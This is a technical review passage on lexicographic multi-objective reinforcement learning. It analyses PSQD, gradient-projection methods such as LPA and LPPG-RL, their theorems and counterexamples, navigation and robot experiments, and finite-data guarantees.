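Theorem 3.1 can be repaired for two subtasks if the actions fill a bounded box, $Q_1$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between actions, and the rewards are bounded. Every action within a distance of $\varepsilon_1/L$ from the best one is then permitted, so the size of the permitted region has a positive lower bound. The integral therefore has a positive lower bound too, and the same proof applies. With a tolerance of zero, the permitted region may be a single point, which makes the integral zero and the soft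 value minus infinity. A continuous version of PSQD therefore needs a positive tolerance to guarantee a finite soft value, as well as to allow for estimation errors.

### Safety mixed with freedom

The indicator $c_1$ compares soft values, which include the reward for future randomness. This can distort a safety filter. Suppose action X costs nothing and leads to a state with one safe action. Action Y costs 2 in safety and leads to a state with ten equally safe actions, and the episode ends after the next step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the soft values are

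$$Q_1(X) = 0 + 0.99 \ln 1 = 0, \qquad Q_1(Y) = -2 + 0.99 \ln 10 = 0.28$$

Y is 2 less safe, so a tolerance of 1 should exclude it, but it passes because it offers more choice afterwards. With a tolerance of 0.25, only Y passes.

Multiplying the safety reward and the tolerance by ten fixes this case, because Y then has a value of −17.7, which is outside the tolerance of 10. So the scale of the safety reward matters even when the tolerance is scaled with it, because it determines how much safety the agent will give up for freedom of movement.

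### Small losses near the obstacle

Rietz and colleagues define their problem with a tolerance on the whole policy's return, but their algorithm applies a tolerance in each state. Small losses can add up over an episode to as much as $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the per-state tolerance, as in lexicographic Q-learning.

Their navigation task gives an example. Its safety reward penalizes the agent by $\exp(-d^2/2)$ per step at a distance $d$ from an obstacle, and by another 10 for each step inside it. Ignoring entropy, an agent at a distance of 1 loses about 0.6 more by moving along the obstacle for one more step than by turning away. A tolerance of 1 permits this at every step. After 20 steps the agent has lost 12.1, more than the 10 to 11 it would lose in a single step inside the obstacle.

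A designer who only cares about collisions may accept this, since the penalty for a single collision far exceeds the tolerance. The filter is less reliable for dangers that build up, such as wear, exposure or many small risks of a crash.

### A scalar reward that comes too late

Rietz and colleagues claim to be the first to show that lexicographic problems in continuous spaces can be reduced to a single reward. The reward is

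$$r_\succ(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\ln c_i(s,a) + r_n(s,a)$$

The formula works because an arbiter that never takes a forbidden action never incurs a future penalty. The Q-value of each penalty term is therefore just the immediate penalty, and only $Q_n$ has to be learned.

But the designer can't write this reward down before training, because each $c_i$ depends on $Q_i$. The designer must solve the first subtask to know which actions to forbid in the second. The weight of 950 in the B and C example had the same drawback.

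The result is also consistent with the proof by Shakerinava and colleagues that no scalar utility can represent strict priority. They require a utility to have finite values and rank all policies correctly. Here every policy with any chance of a forbidden action scores minus infinity, whether it breaks the limit once or crashes at every step. The reward therefore identifies a best policy within the tolerance but can't rank the policies that break the limit.

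Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) pursue a related goal in *Safety embedding*, a report on work in progress. They redesign an environment with separate task and safety objectives so that safety always has priority.

### Which policy the safety values describe

In the theory, the indicators use the values of the higher-priority subtasks under the final arbiter policy, because Russell and Zimdars showed that values learned for any other policy can suffer from the illusion of control. The published algorithm doesn't do this. When it adapts subtask $n$, it updates only that subtask's networks, so $Q_1$ keeps its values from pre-training, when the agent was trained only on the first subtask. Rietz and colleagues confirm in their study of tolerances that $Q_1$ does not change while the agent learns the second subtask. In conference slides of the same title, Rietz, Schaffernicht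 and colleagues (2024) write the constraint in terms of the already-learned optimal Q-functions.

As on the endless road, $Q_1$ can then overestimate the agent's safety return. If the agent faces the three-action choice at every step and the numbers in the table are immediate rewards, the pre-trained $Q_1$ is 0 for action 1, ignoring entropy. The arbiter's safety reward averages −0.44 per step, so its safety return is −44 with a discount factor of 0.99.

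In this example the differences between the actions are the same under both policies, so the permitted set doesn't change. It could change in a larger problem, because an action may be harmless if the agent behaves cautiously afterwards but dangerous if it then pursues the second subtask.

Updating $Q_1$ along with the policy would change the permitted set whenever the policy changed, but the proofs require the set to stay fixed. A bad policy could also reinforce itself, as it did for the SARSA agent guarding the store. Keeping $Q_1$ fixed is reasonable, and a designer can at least inspect the permitted set before the second subtask has any influence.

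### Driving around an obstacle

Rietz and colleagues tested PSQD on a simulated plane of 20 by 20 units. The agent moves in steps of length 1 in any direction, and a ∩-shaped obstacle lies between much of the plane and a goal area at the top. The first subtask is to avoid the obstacle. The second is to reach the top, with a penalty of 5 per step until the agent gets there.

The untrained combination never hit the obstacle, but it sometimes failed to reach the goal. When it started in the middle, the agent drove up into the ∩ and stayed there. Its second Q-function came from an agent that was free to drive straight through, so positions under the arch looked close to the goal. As with the robot at the depot, the values were based on a next move that the arbiter would never make.

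Adaptation solved the problem by lowering the values inside the ∩, and the agent learned to drive out and around it. The version that used only recorded data did about as well as the one that collected new experience, and both matched the returns of a reference path planner.

A third subtask, reaching the right-hand side, showed that the priority order changes the agent's path. The agent drove up first and then across when the top was ranked above the side, and drove across first when the ranking was reversed.

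For a comparison with other methods, Rietz and colleagues trained five baselines:

| Baseline | How it handles the two subtasks |
|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | Penalises the new policy for differing from the pre-trained avoidance policy |
| PPO | Does the same within the PPO objective |
| Soft Q-decomposition | Adds the Q-functions, learned under the arbiter's policy |
| Soft Q-learning composition | Adds the Q-functions, each learned for its own best policy |
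| PSQD with a penalty | Replaces minus infinity with a penalty of 100 for each forbidden action |

Only PSQD kept collisions at zero while it learned to reach the goal. It earned less reward on the second subtask than some baselines, because they took a shorter route through the obstacle.

The reward scales made it hard for the two methods that add Q-functions to avoid the obstacle. The penalty for a step inside the obstacle is at most 11, about the same as for two extra steps on the way to the goal. An agent that maximises the sum should therefore drive through the obstacle whenever the way around is much longer. Its collisions show that the weights were wrong for avoiding the obstacle, but a sum with other weights might still have worked.

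In the penalty version, the penalty of 100 equals the total penalty for 20 steps outside the goal area, so any detour of fewer than 20 extra steps should give a higher return. If the agent still drove through the obstacle where such a detour existed, it had probably failed to learn the optimal policy for its own reward. Removing forbidden actions before the agent chooses means it doesn't have to learn that they are bad.

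LPPO would have been the most relevant baseline, but Rietz and colleagues left it out, describing the methods of Skalse and colleagues as limited to discrete problems. This is true of LDQN, but Qiu and colleagues later ran LPPO with continuous actions, so the comparison was possible.

PSQD also trained without collisions only while the agent was learning the second subtask. Pre-training puts no restrictions on the agent, so the avoidance agent learned about the obstacle by hitting it, and the agent trained on the goal alone had no reason to go around it.

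### Moving a robot arm

The second experiment used a simulated Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm whose actions set nine joint positions. The state has 18 numbers, a position and a velocity for each joint. The first subtask gives a penalty of 10 whenever any joint is inside a forbidden block of space. The second rewards the arm for bringing its hand closer to a target, with a bonus of 100 for reaching it.

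The untrained combination stayed out of the block, and adaptation considerably improved its returns. A baseline that added the two pre-trained Q-functions took a shorter path through the block.

Here too, the baseline's failure depends on the reward values. The bonus for reaching the target is as large as the penalty for ten steps inside the block, so the summed reward can favour the shortcut through it. *PSQD*, from the frietz58 account that publishes the paper's code, attributes the collision to poor reward scales or regularisation coefficients. The test shows that PSQD's sampling can work with nine-dimensional actions, which uniform sampling of candidates could hardly have handled. But it used only one arm, one fixed block and one target, so it provides little evidence about moving obstacles or a crowded workspace.

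### Finding a tolerance that works

Rietz and colleagues name the choice of tolerances as the method's main limitation. The tolerances are on the scale of the Q-functions, which may be hard to estimate when neural networks represent them. They varied the tolerance for obstacle avoidance in the navigation task, with five training runs for each value:

| Tolerance | Avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the goal |
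|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1 or 0.25 | Optimal | No improvement |
| 0.63 or 1.58 | Near-optimal | Considerable improvement |
| 3.98, 10 or 100 | Drives through the obstacle | Optimal |

The smallest values left the agent with so few permitted actions that none helped it towards the goal. The useful range lay somewhere between 0.25 and 3.98.

The upper end is lower than expected from the reward function. A step into the obstacle incurs a penalty of at least 10, so a tolerance of 3.98 should have ruled it out, unless the discount factor was very low. A likely explanation is that the neural network smoothed the sudden drop at the obstacle's edge, so actions leading just inside looked only slightly worse than safe ones. If so, a designer can't calculate a safe tolerance from the reward function and has to examine the learned values.

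Rietz and colleagues recommend looking at $Q_1$ in a few key states and picking a tolerance that excludes the unwanted actions. With many action dimensions, random samples of actions give approximate values for the best, the worst and the percentiles of $Q_1$. The procedure is practical when the designer knows where the dangers are, but it offers no protection in states nobody checked, and the same tolerance has to be used in all states.

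Qiu and colleagues also object that the method can fail when the subtasks' Q-values differ in scale, and that it relies on a computationally intensive grid search to estimate continuous values. The first criticism is correct to the extent that each tolerance has to fit its own subtask, although a large second reward cannot override the first as it can in a sum. The second doesn't match the published description, in which PSQD draws random candidates, with the help of learned sampling networks for the arm. Drawing and testing candidates at every step still takes more computation than producing an action with a single policy network.

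### Later work on separate Q-functions

Work on machine ethics also combines Q-functions in order of priority. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that must obey norms while pursuing a reward. One variant compares actions by three Q-functions. The first counts expected violations, with a reward of −1 for each, the second counts failures to comply with norms that the agent has defeated, and the third is the ordinary reward. A longer variant ranks five Q-functions and puts reaching the goal third. The three-function version is more practical in that nobody has to specify which states are goals. If the Q-functions come from separate greedy agents, either variant could get stuck in the same way as PSQD's untrained combination.

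The later *LexiSafe* (2026) also reuses recorded data. It trains entirely offline, in several phases, and allows a hierarchy of safety objectives above the reward. It criticises earlier lexicographic methods for relying mainly on live exploration and for lacking guarantees on how much data they need. PSQD can avoid live exploration during adaptation, but it lacks such guarantees because its theorems do not involve data.

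PSQD's code is public, but no independent replication of its experiments appears to have been published by October 2026. Qiu and colleagues discuss the method but do not use it as a baseline.

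## Projecting lower-priority gradients

PSQD limits which actions are available when optimizing the second objective. A policy-gradient method can instead limit how the second objective changes the policy during training. LA2C and LPPO do this with learned multipliers on the higher objectives, while gradient projection removes the part of a lower objective's gradient that would reduce a higher objective's return.

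### The projected step

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the return $J_i$ with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$. If the agent moves the parameters by a small step $\alpha d$, then

$$J_i(\theta + \alpha d) \approx J_i(\theta) + \alpha\, g_i \cdot d$$

To first order, moving along $d$ does not decrease $J_i$ as long as $g_i \cdot d \ge 0$. The directions that meet this condition are those within 90° of $g_i$, and they form a half-space.

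Suppose the policy has two parameters, with $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Their product is −1, so a step along $g_2$ would reduce the first return. Projection subtracts the conflicting part:

$$d = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\, g_1 = (-1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1)$$

A step along $(0, 1)$ leaves the first return unchanged and raises the second at a rate of $g_2 \cdot d = 1$, half the rate of a step along $g_2$ itself. If $g_2$ had been $(1, 1)$, there would be no conflict and the agent would use it without projection.

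The projected direction is still a weighted sum of gradients, with a weight of 1 on $g_1$. But the agent recalculates the weight at every step, so it doesn't have to wait for a multiplier to rise. In the example with policies B and C, the safety gradient is −0.1 and the task gradient is 95. Projection gives $95 - 950 \times 0.1 = 0$, so the agent gets the break-even weight of 950 in a single step.

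Projection protects the first objective but does not improve it. In the two-parameter example, moving along $(1, 0)$ would still raise $J_1$, but the projected update moves along $(0, 1)$ and leaves $J_1$ unchanged. A complete algorithm therefore also needs a rule for when to train on each objective.

### A third objective

With three objectives, the third gradient has to respect two half-spaces, and projecting onto one can push the direction out of the other. Take a policy with three parameters and these gradients:

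$$g_1 = (1, 0, 0), \qquad g_2 = (-1, 1, 0), \qquad g_3 = (-1, -1, 1)$$

Projecting $g_3$ onto the first half-space gives $(0, -1, 1)$, which still conflicts with $g_2$. Projecting that vector onto the second half-space gives $(-0.5, -0.5, 1)$, which no longer conflicts with $g_2$. But its dot product with $g_1$ is −0.5, so the second projection has reintroduced a conflict with $g_1$.

A suitable direction is $(0, 0, 1)$, which leaves the first two returns unchanged and raises the third. Repeating the two projections approaches this direction because each round halves the remaining conflict, but a single pass does not reach it.

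### Why thresholds break the Bellman equation

Tercan and Prabhu use projection for a problem with thresholds fixed in advance. Each objective except the last has a level $\tau_i$ above which more return adds no value, as with the cap in the 1998 algorithm. They contrast such thresholds (for example, "arrive within 30 minutes") with tolerances measured from the best attainable return (for example, "take at most 20 per cent longer than the fastest route").

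The order of the thresholds matters only when no policy can meet them all; otherwise, the problem is a constrained MDP. When the thresholds conflict, one could add constraints one at a time until the problem has no solution, but as Tercan and Prabhu point out, it is hard to tell an impossible problem from one that the agent is slow to learn.

For such problems the Bellman equation, and with it Q-learning, can fail, because the equation builds the best plan from the start out of the best plans from later states. Tercan and Prabhu give the example of a driver with a budget for tolls. Suppose the budget is 10 and the only road to a certain city costs 8. From there, the driver can take a scenic road with a toll of 5 or a dull one that is free. The scenic road is the best choice for a trip that starts in the city, since its toll is within the budget, but it brings the total for the whole trip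 to 13. The right choice depends on how much the driver has already spent, which is not part of the state.

With one budget, the remedy is to include the remaining budget in the state. Tercan and Prabhu prove that this turns the problem into one with a single reward. With several thresholds, the designer would also have to find out which ones the agent can meet together.

Their main counterexample is a maze of three by three squares. The arXiv version gives it as a picture, and an earlier anonymous submission, *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prints it as text:

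| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | free | goal | free |
| Centre | penalty | penalty | free |
| Bottom | free | start | free |

The first objective is to reach the goal, which gives a reward of $R$, and the second is to avoid the penalty squares. The desired route takes four moves around the right-hand side, while the direct route takes two and crosses a penalty square.

Suppose a Q-learning agent has a threshold of $R$ for the first objective. With discounting, only the final move into the goal has a value that high. Everywhere else the agent falls short, so it considers only the first objective and takes the direct route through the penalty. Without discounting, every move has value $R$ because the goal remains within reach. The agent can then walk into a wall forever, since this avoids all penalties.

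A tolerance $\delta$ on each action fails too. At the start, the agent must be allowed to turn right, which lowers the value from $\gamma R$ to $\gamma^3 R$. In the top right corner, it must not be allowed to bump into the wall, which lowers the value from $R$ to $\gamma R$. These requirements are

$$\delta \ge \gamma(1 - \gamma^2)R \qquad \text{and} \qquad \delta < (1 - \gamma)R$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 1$, the tolerance would have to be at least 0.0197 and below 0.01. Both requirements can be met only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.62.

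A related failure occurs in a taller maze, even when the second objective encourages the agent to finish. Each detour takes two extra steps, and the agent should take only those that avoid the larger penalties. Because of discounting, the same detour loses more value near the goal, so a per-action tolerance large enough to allow a worthwhile detour late in the maze also allows needless ones earlier. Tercan and Prabhu also tried a SARSA-based version, but its policy kept oscillating.

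### How this fits with the convergence theorems of 2022

The claim that earlier methods lack guarantees is consistent with the theorems of Skalse and colleagues, because those theorems concern strict priority rather than thresholds. Tercan and Prabhu acknowledge this in their discussion of related work and say that the 2022 paper does not address their question.

The small maze doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem either. With discounting, the direct route is strictly better for the first objective, so a strictly lexicographic agent should cross the penalty square. Without discounting, the theorem doesn't apply, because it requires every policy to reach a terminal state and an agent in the maze can keep walking into a wall forever.

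The claim about the Bellman equation also has exceptions. Gábor and colleagues had already given conditions under which the equation holds for ranked criteria, in a special class of problems where one can evaluate a policy on each criterion independently. The planning method of Wray and colleagues also has a convergence proof, but Tercan and Prabhu object that the tolerances it needs are usually too tight to express what users want.

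### Lexicographic Projection Optimisation

Their alternative compares the whole policy's return with each threshold, so it doesn't need a threshold that works in every state. The 2024 paper calls it the Lexicographic Projection Algorithm (LPA), and the anonymous submission calls it Lexicographic Projection Optimization. Tercan had studied the same problem in a 2022 master's thesis, *Solving MDPs with Thresholded Lexicographic Ordering Using Reinforcement Learning*.

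LPA trains on one objective at a time. Its direction-finding routine takes the gradients, the current returns, the thresholds and three settings, an angle $\Delta$, a switch called AC and a buffer $b$. It then works as follows:

1. It finds the highest-priority objective that is still below its threshold. If all thresholds are met, it takes the last objective.
2. It starts with that objective's gradient and projects it in turn against the gradient of each more important objective.
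3. If AC is on, it skips objectives whose returns exceed their thresholds by more than $b$, since they have some return to spare.
4. It checks the final direction against all the objectives it has to respect. If the direction fails, the routine returns nothing and training stops.

The angle $\Delta$ makes the projection more cautious. Instead of allowing any direction within 90 degrees of $g_1$, the routine allows only those within $90° - \Delta$, which form a cone. With $g_1 = (1, 0)$, $g_2 = (-1, 1)$ and an angle of 10 degrees, the projected direction is about $(0.14, 0.80)$ instead of $(0, 1)$. It raises the first return slightly, which leaves a margin for error. (As printed, the final check rejects directions exactly on the edge of the cone, which is where projection puts them. The program presumably accepts them.)

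Proposition 5.1 of Tercan and Prabhu covers concave objectives whose gradients change at a limited rate. For small enough steps, it states that no objective already above its threshold falls, and that the one in training rises until it reaches its optimum or no sufficiently safe direction remains. With two objectives, a constant $L$ limiting the rate of change and an angle $\phi$ between the gradients, the protected objective does not fall if

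$$\alpha \le \frac{2 \sin\Delta\, \|g_1\|}{L \sin(\Delta + \phi)\, \|g_2\|}$$

When $\Delta = 0$, the limit is zero, so plain half-space projection has no guarantee for any nonzero step. The limit also shrinks to zero as the first objective approaches its maximum, because $g_1$ shrinks to zero. A threshold well below the maximum avoids this.

For three objectives, the proposition is false as stated. The gradients in the earlier three-parameter example could belong to linear objectives, which are concave and have constant gradients. With an angle of 2 degrees, the routine's single pass still produces a direction that conflicts with $g_1$, so training stops. But the direction $(0.1, 0.3, 1)$ raises all three returns and lies well inside all three cones.

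The proposition has little relevance to trained agents in any case, because expected return is rarely a concave function of a neural network's weights and the proof assumes exact gradients.

Tercan and Prabhu first tested LPA on two simple functions of two variables, with a threshold of −0.5 on the first. With AC off, the first function ended at −0.450 and the second at −0.580. With AC on, the first ended closer to its threshold, at −0.496, which let the second rise to −0.554, though the path zigzagged. For the functions as printed, the second can reach at most about −0.438 without the first falling below its threshold, so both runs apparently stopped well short of the best value.

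### Lexicographic REINFORCE

REINFORCE is a policy-gradient method without a critic. After each episode, it makes each action taken more or less likely according to the return that followed. Lexicographic REINFORCE computes one such gradient per objective, passes them to the routine above and updates the policy with the result. It uses the rewards from that single episode to check whether a threshold is met, so a lucky episode can switch training to the next objective too early.

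In one maze, the first objective was to avoid penalty squares and the second was to finish quickly. Seven of ten training runs produced a policy that met both objectives in 90 per cent of episodes. In another maze, the first objective was to reach the goal and the second was to avoid penalties, the combination on which thresholded Q-learning fails. Four of ten runs succeeded after 4,000 episodes. The method can therefore find policies that thresholded Q-learning cannot, but it did so unreliably even in tiny mazes.

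The third task was Fruit Tree Navigation, in which the agent makes five left-or-right choices to reach one of 32 fruits, each with six nutritional values. In results averaged over three runs, the method could find the desired fruit when the angle $\Delta$ was suitable, while thresholded Q-learning and projection with $\Delta = 0$ both failed. The result was sensitive to $\Delta$, so the angle needs to be tuned.

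### LPPG-RL

In November 2025, Qiu and colleagues published LPPG-RL, which drops the thresholds and returns to strict priority. It works with any policy-gradient algorithm, and their experiments use the PPO version, LPPG-PPO. One policy network chooses actions, and a critic with one output per objective supplies the advantages. For each update, the program computes the gradient of every objective and looks for the permitted direction closest to the gradient of a chosen objective $N$:

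$$\min_d \|d - g_N\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i \cdot d \ge -\epsilon_i \quad \text{for all } i \le N$$

The tolerance $\epsilon_i$ applies to each update separately, so losses within the tolerance could add up without limit over many updates. Qiu and colleagues set $\epsilon_i$ to zero in all their experiments.

Finding the closest permitted direction matters because other permitted directions can worsen the lower-priority objective. Let $g_1 = (1, 0)$, $g_2 = (1, 1)$ and $g_3 = (-2, -1)$. Projecting $g_3$ onto the two half-spaces in turn gives $(0, -1)$ and then $(0.5, -0.5)$. This direction satisfies both constraints, but its dot product with $g_3$ is −0.5, so following it would reduce the third objective. The closest permitted direction is zero, so no step can improve the third objective without worsening one of the others.

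To find it, LPPG-RL uses Dykstra's algorithm, which remembers what each earlier projection removed. It keeps a correction $r_i$ for each constraint, initially zero, and cycles through them:

$$y = d + r_i, \qquad d \leftarrow y - \frac{\min(0,\, g_i \cdot y)}{\|g_i\|^2}\, g_i, \qquad r_i \leftarrow y - d$$

In the example, the first round ends at $(0.5, -0.5)$, like simple projection. The second ends at $(0.25, -0.25)$, the third at $(0.125, -0.125)$, and so on towards zero. (The formula in the main text of the paper leaves $r_i$ out of one term, but the pseudocode in its appendix is correct.)

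With three objectives, Dykstra's algorithm took 0.93 milliseconds per projection, while OSQP, the fastest of three general-purpose solvers, took 18.3. With 20 objectives, Dykstra's algorithm took 22 milliseconds and OSQP took 87. With 100 objectives, Dykstra's algorithm took about 3 seconds, slightly longer than OSQP. All the solvers found the same direction to within one part in a million, so the choice of solver affects only speed.

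### Subproblem exploration

LPPG-RL draws $N$ uniformly at random from the objectives for each update, which Qiu and colleagues call subproblem exploration. If $N$ were always the last objective, the agent would protect the higher objectives but rarely improve them. When $N = 1$, the agent follows $g_1$ and ignores the lower-priority objectives. When $N = 2$, it follows $g_2$ as far as the first objective allows.

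If the closest direction is zero, the program lowers $N$ by one and tries again. This almost never happens with a neural network. The policy for the simplest test task has about 8,800 weights and three objectives, and the direction is exactly zero only if the gradients line up perfectly, which noisy estimates almost never do. The pseudocode is stricter and lowers $N$ only if zero is the only permitted direction. When there are more weights than objectives, some nonzero direction is always perpendicular to all the gradients, so this condition is never met. In practice, subproblem exploration therefore consists of choosing $N$ at random.

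Qiu and colleagues say that the method needs no additional hyperparameters, but selecting objectives with equal probability is a design choice. With ten objectives, the agent would directly optimize the most important one in only a tenth of its updates.

### What the convergence theorem requires

Theorem 1 of Qiu and colleagues states that LPPG-RL converges to a local or global lexicographic optimum under three conditions:

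1. The learning rates of the policy and the critic meet the usual conditions for actor-critic methods, so the policy's rate shrinks relative to the critic's.
2. Each return $J_i$ is twice differentiable in the policy's parameters, with a Hessian, or matrix of second derivatives, that is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L_i$. (The proof uses a different condition, that the size of the Hessian is at most $L_i$.)
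3. Every policy step satisfies
$$\alpha \le \min_i \frac{2\, g_i \cdot d}{L_i \|d\|^2}$$

The third condition makes the theorem inapplicable whenever projection changes the gradient. A projected direction lies on the boundary of a half-space, so $g_i \cdot d = 0$ for at least one objective and the largest permitted step is zero. In the first example, $g_1 \cdot (0, 1) = 0$, so the condition does not allow the agent to move. Zero-length steps also violate the first condition, which requires the steps to add up to infinity.

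The theorem takes the minimum over all objectives, which would also rule out many steps with $N = 1$. In the example, a step along $g_1$ reduces the second return, so the bound is negative. The supporting lemma takes the minimum over only objectives 1 to $N$, which must be the intended meaning.

Even with valid steps, the proof would be incomplete. It applies a convergence result for a single objective, whose gradient converges to zero. At a lexicographic optimum, the second objective's gradient need not be zero, because the first objective may prevent further progress on the second. The proof also doesn't identify a single function that the random mixture of directions increases.

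Theorem 2 gives a lower bound on the change in each return after one update:

$$J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi) \ge \frac{\alpha\, g_i \cdot d}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2\gamma C_i}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2}}$$

Here $\eta$ limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies, and $C_i$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage. For a protected objective on the boundary, the first term is zero and only the possible loss remains, although Qiu and colleagues present the whole expression as a bound on improvement. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C_i = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the bound allows a loss of up to 14 in one update. Smaller steps reduce both $C_i$ and $\eta$, and therefore the permitted loss.

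### Finite steps and noisy gradients

The projection's guarantee is only first-order, so a finite step can still lower a higher-priority return if that return is curved. For example, let $J_1 = x - y^2/2$ and start the agent at the origin, where $g_1 = (1, 0)$. With $g_2 = (-1, 1)$, the projected direction is again $(0, 1)$. A step of 0.1 takes the agent to $(0, 0.1)$, where $J_1$ is −0.005. A step a tenth as long loses a hundredth as much, but the agent needs ten times as many steps to cover the same distance, so the total loss falls about tenfold. The cone of Tercan and Prabhu addresses the problem more directly. With an angle of 10 degrees, any step size up to 0.44 leaves $J_1$ no lower than before.

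Noise is harder to deal with, because errors in the estimated gradient do not cancel after projection. Suppose the true $g_1$ is $(1, 0)$, but the agent estimates it as $(1, 0.5)$ half the time and $(1, -0.5)$ the other half. Projecting $g_2 = (-1, 1)$ then gives $(-0.6, 1.2)$ or $(0.2, 0.4)$. Along these directions the first return changes at rates of −0.6 and 0.2, an average of −0.2. Shorter steps don't help, because they reduce progress on the second return in the same proportion as the decline in the first. The agent needs more data per gradient or a wider safety margin.

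The problem gets worse near the best first return, where the true gradient is small relative to the noise. Let $J_1 = -x^2/2$ and $J_2 = y - x$, with the same noise in the second component of $g_1$, and let the agent choose $N = 1$ and $N = 2$ equally often. With small steps, it settles around $x = -0.5$, where the first return is 0.125 below its maximum. If the second reward is ten times as large, it settles around $x = -1.3$, where the first return is 0.84 below its maximum. With an equally weighted sum, the shortfalls would be 0.5 and 50, respectively. Projection is therefore much less sensitive to the scale of the rewards, but noise makes it somewhat sensitive.

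The optimiser can also undo a projection. Tercan and Prabhu used Adam, which rescales each parameter's step separately. For example, if $g_1 = (1, 1)$, the projected direction is $(1, -1)$ and Adam doubles the second component, the step becomes $(1, -2)$, which reduces the first return. This can happen even with the cone and an exact gradient.

### Navigation tests

Qiu and colleagues tested LPPG-PPO on a simulated map of ten by ten units with an obstacle between the start and one or two goals. The agent's priorities, in order, are to stay on the map, avoid the obstacle and reach a goal. The first task has one goal. The second adds another goal as a fourth priority, and the third reverses the order of the two goals. Episodes last up to 100 steps and end early if the agent leaves the map.

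The baselines were LPA, LPPO and LPPG-PPO without subproblem exploration. The table gives average returns over ten training runs of a million steps each. The best possible returns are 100 for staying on the map and 0 for avoiding the obstacle.

| Task | Method | Stay on map | Avoid obstacle | Higher-priority goal | Lower-priority goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | LPA | 100 | −19 | 714 | |
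| | LPPO | 100 | −20 | 740 | |
| | LPPG-PPO, no exploration | 100 | −12 | 704 | |
| | LPPG-PPO | 98 | 0 | 427 | |
| Two goals | LPA | 98 | 0 | 631 | 246 |
| | LPPO | 100 | −10 | 753 | 382 |
| | LPPG-PPO, no exploration | 98 | 0 | 199 | 604 |
| | LPPG-PPO | 96 | 0 | 587 | 459 |
| Goals reversed | LPA | 97 | 0 | 603 | −39 |
| | LPPO | 100 | −10 | 785 | 197 |
| | LPPG-PPO, no exploration | 98 | 0 | 258 | 612 |
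| | LPPG-PPO | 97 | 0 | 591 | 426 |

LPPG-PPO succeeded most clearly in the task with one goal, where it was the only algorithm that reliably avoided the obstacle. LPPO scored well on the goal but went through the obstacle in all three tasks. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to LPPO's sensitivity to its multiplier settings and say it can need a grid search, but they don't report how thoroughly they tuned it.

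The runs without subproblem exploration confirm that projection alone doesn't establish priorities. In both two-goal tasks, the agent did better on the less important goal, as one would expect if every update aimed at the last objective. Qiu and colleagues suggest that biased gradient estimates are another cause. The estimates are biased because early experience covers few states, and an update direction that harms the more important goal can then look permitted. The agent goes on to gather more experience near the less important goal, which reinforces the bias.

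In the paper's evaluation, a subtask counts as complete if its return is good enough, and by that standard only LPPG-PPO completed every subtask. Under strict priority, however, LPA's averages rank higher in both tasks with two goals. In one, LPA led 98 to 96 on staying on the map. In the other, the two algorithms tied on the first two objectives, and LPA led 603 to 591 on the more important goal. These gaps are smaller than the variation between runs, so they don't prove that LPA is better. LPA's low scores on the last goal may reflect its thresholds. If the threshold for the previous goal was out of reach, continuing to optimize that goal was the correct behavior.

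LPPG-PPO's score on its top priority was the lowest in two tasks and tied for lowest in the third. Qiu and colleagues aimed to demonstrate zero constraint violations, but a score of 98 means that some episodes ended early because the agent left the map. If it left halfway through on average, this happened in about 4 per cent of episodes. The researchers attribute the shortfall to leftover exploration noise. Finite steps and noisy gradients could have the same effect, especially since the program's mini-batches contain only 64 steps, less than one full episode. The experiments can't separate these causes, but testing the final policies without exploration and repeating the training with larger batches would help.

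### A walking robot

The last test used Humanoid, a simulated robot with 17 controllable joints, from the MuJoCo physics simulator. Staying upright ranked first, moving forward second and saving energy third. The only baseline was ordinary PPO, trained on the standard weighted sum of the same rewards. Results are averages over five runs of seven million steps each.

| Method | Staying upright | Moving forward | Energy cost |
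|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 571 | 62 | 27 |
| LPPG-PPO | 543 | 108 | 16 |

LPPG-PPO moved forward faster and used less energy, but PPO did better on the first objective, staying upright, so strict priority favours PPO. Qiu and colleagues explain that random sampling leaves only part of the training for staying upright. Each upright step earns 5, so the scores correspond to about 109 steps for LPPG-PPO and 114 for PPO, while a standard Humanoid episode lasts up to 1,000. Both robots therefore fell early, and LPPG-PPO improved its speed and energy use before it had learned to stay upright.

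None of these tests includes PSQD or a standard algorithm for safe reinforcement learning, such as constrained policy optimisation or PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on the safety cost. The results therefore don't show whether projection is safer than methods designed for constraints. No independent re-test of LPPG-RL appears to have been published by October 2026.

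## Guarantees from a finite amount of data

The convergence theorems for lexicographic Q-learning, LA2C, LPPO and LPPG-RL are asymptotic, so they don't bound how long an agent may perform badly before it converges. Two more recent papers give bounds for finite data. *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, by Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), bounds how much an agent loses while it learns by trial and error. *LexiSafe*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues (February 2026), bounds how much recorded data an agent needs if it can't interact with its environment.

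### Regret and sample complexity

Regret is the total shortfall during learning. If $\pi_k$ is the agent's policy in episode $k$ and $\pi^*$ is a lexicographically optimal policy, the regret on objective $i$ after $K$ episodes is

$$R_i(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_i(\pi^*) - J_i(\pi_k)\big)$$

An agent that follows policy C instead of B for 1,000 episodes has a safety regret of 100 and a task regret of −95,000. The task regret is negative because the agent did better on the task by breaking the ranking. Negative task regret can also hide other mistakes, since one episode of C cancels the task regret of about 31 episodes of A. Safety regret can't cancel in this way, because no policy beats $\pi^*$ on the first objective.

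Sample complexity is the amount of data an agent needs for its policy to be within a chosen error $e$ of the best policy, with at least a stated probability. Unlike regret, it does not include the losses during learning. An agent that loses 1 per episode for 10,000 episodes and nothing afterwards has a regret of 10,000, but it reaches the optimum. An agent that loses 0.05 in every episode has a regret of only 500 after 10,000 episodes, but its policy never comes within 0.01 of the best.

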